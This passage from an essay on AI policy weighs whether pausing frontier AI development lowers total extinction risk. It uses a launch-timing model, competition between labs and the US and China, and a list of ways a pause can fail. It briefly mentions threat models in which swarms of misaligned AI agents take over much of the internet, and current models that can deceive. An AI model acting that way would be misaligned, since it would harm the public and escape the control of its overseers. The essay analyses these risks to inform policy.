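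In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise almost worthless. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay this by 84 days. He would welcome three extra months of life, but points out that the company could instead give up the project. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer waiting period only if its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

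Competition limits what a company can achieve alone. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped for a year, its rivals would soon reach the same capabilities, and the world would gain a few months at most unless they followed its example. Even all the American companies acting together could not count on gaining two years. Lifland concludes that a long enough slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

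### Does waiting reduce the danger at all?

Waiting could increase the total risk, because other dangers continue during a delay. In a footnote, Bostrom summarises Binder's simple 2021 model of this choice. Under that model, humanity should launch superintelligence when the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch is improving equals the background risk of extinction.

The rule follows from multiplying two probabilities. If h is the yearly hazard rate from everything except superintelligence, and p(t) is the risk of a launch after t years, the chance of surviving both is

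e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is highest when −p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h, where p(t) is the risk of death from AI if it is launched at time t, −p′(t) is the speed at which that risk is falling, and h is the yearly rate of death from other dangers. Before that point, waiting another year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from other dangers, and afterwards it reduces it by less. If p falls at a steady proportional rate r, the best time to launch is once p reaches h / (h + r). In the next table, p starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

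| Background risk of extinction | Launch when AI risk has fallen to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a century | 0.1 per cent | 44 years |
| 20 per cent a century | 2 per cent | 15 years |
| 1 per cent a year | 8.7 per cent | 1.3 years |

On these assumptions, a slowdown of a year or two is much too short for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, unless the world is extremely dangerous in other ways. Under the same rule, a safety discovery could make extinction more likely. A government that fears a nuclear attack may face a 1 per cent yearly risk of its own destruction, while humanity as a whole faces far less. Suppose researchers publish a technique that reduces the risk posed by an AI launch from 12 to 8 per cent. The government now has a reason to launch immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait.

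Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a more general reason to doubt that slower is safer. They show that slowing down can raise total risk when the danger depends only on the level of technology. For example, there might be a stage at which people can build weapons that would end civilisation but can't yet defend against them, with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 9.5 per cent if the world gets through this stage in 50 years, but 18 per cent if progress is half as fast and it takes 100 years. Bostrom describes an earlier version of the argument by Aschenbrenner, in which societies also need to grow rich before they spend heavily on safety, so faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it raises the danger in the short run.

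Whether a slowdown reduces the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. If each new invention carries a one-off risk of disaster at first use that preparation can't reduce, speed makes no difference to the total. If preparation reduces the risk, slowing down helps. Superintelligence looks more like the second kind, since nearly everyone in the debate expects safety work to make a launch less dangerous. But AI short of superintelligence could also create a dangerous stage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet, and Bostrom lists new biological weapons and swarms of autonomous drones among the dangers of systems just short of full capability. A slowdown at that stage would prolong exposure to these dangers. If they brought the yearly risk of extinction to 1 per cent, a one-year wait would have to cut AI risk by about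 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, even on the total view.

Stephen McAleese compares the risk from AI with all other risks to humanity. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to the others combined, and to increase it if that danger is small, because superintelligence could help prevent the other disasters. This is a useful first check, but it can mislead because the effect of a delay depends on how much of the AI risk each year removes. Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk and all other dangers together carry 10 per cent a century. Waiting a year adds only about 0.1 per cent from the other dangers, so safety work has to remove just a hundredth of the AI risk to offset it. If safety work removed none, the delay would increase the total risk however large the danger from AI.

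Nesov replies that a world able to pause AI could probably control its other man-made dangers too. This is more plausible for the thousand-year pause he had in mind than for an agreement among a few companies, which have no authority over nuclear weapons or biological laboratories. But the case for a short slowdown depends less on this reply, because a single year at ordinary levels of background risk adds so little danger.

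### How a pause can fail

A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen, and several concern who continues the work. Development might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, it might move from civilian laboratories to military ones, which face less outside scrutiny and have more interest in destructive uses. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Embedded evaluators address part of this problem by checking what companies do, but they can work only in companies and countries that let them in.

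Another danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving unseen while developers pause the training of large models. Developers can then make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and society will have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay shows how much progress can continue while one large training run waits. A delay that short does little harm, but a long one could lead to the sudden jump that safety researchers want to avoid. This is a good reason to limit research as well as training, as Lifland's group recommends in proposing caps on the computing power used for AI research.

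The remaining ways a pause could fail are political. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If those who warn of disaster get no pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them. Regulators might produce paperwork that slows useful products and leaves the real dangers untouched, or build an enforcement system that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Each person now alive would then lose more than 1,200 expected years, so even a 1 per cent chance of a permanent ban would be as bad for them as 0.9 points of added risk. A one-year pause would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 points, instead of 0.6, to be worthwhile for them.

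The same calculation can include the other failures. Suppose a year's slowdown has a 60 per cent chance of cutting a 10 per cent risk to 8 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance of pushing work to careless developers and raising the risk to 11 per cent. The expected fall is 0.8 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the delay for people now alive. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected fall is 0.5 points, which is too little for people now alive but still more than enough on the total view if other dangers are small. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his list of failures, so it is a set of warnings about how to design a pause and cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good.

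### The case for a short pause near the end

Many of these failures are less likely if the pause is short and comes late. Chips and algorithms improve less in a few months than in ten years, rivals have less time to catch up, and an emergency rule has less time to become permanent. Safety research may also achieve more if the pause comes late. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to doing psychology experiments on bacteria, but considers current models an almost endless source of insight. If today's models are just as poor a guide to superintelligence, that would be a reason to pause even later.

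Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress shows the size of this advantage. Long before the system exists, a year of research cuts a 20 per cent risk by 1 point, about twice what people now alive need to justify the wait. Once developers have the finished system, a little under four months of research cuts a 15 per cent risk by 4.5 points, more than 25 times what they need. Even with a much weaker burst, the late months would still be worth far more than the early ones.

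It would be hard to get everyone to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. A company with a system it could launch would have to hold it back while rivals a few months behind caught up, and OpenAI cites a "real competitive cost" from its September pause alone, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Someone would also have to recognise when to stop. Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is too dangerous to release are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, and AI that speeds up its own development would leave less time to resolve them.

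This makes the July statement more important than its modest request suggests. Building the means to pause sacrifices no galaxies or lives until someone uses them, and governments could hardly invent ways to verify a halt in the few months when they needed it. Lifland would rather pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Under either plan, talks have to start well before the finished system exists.
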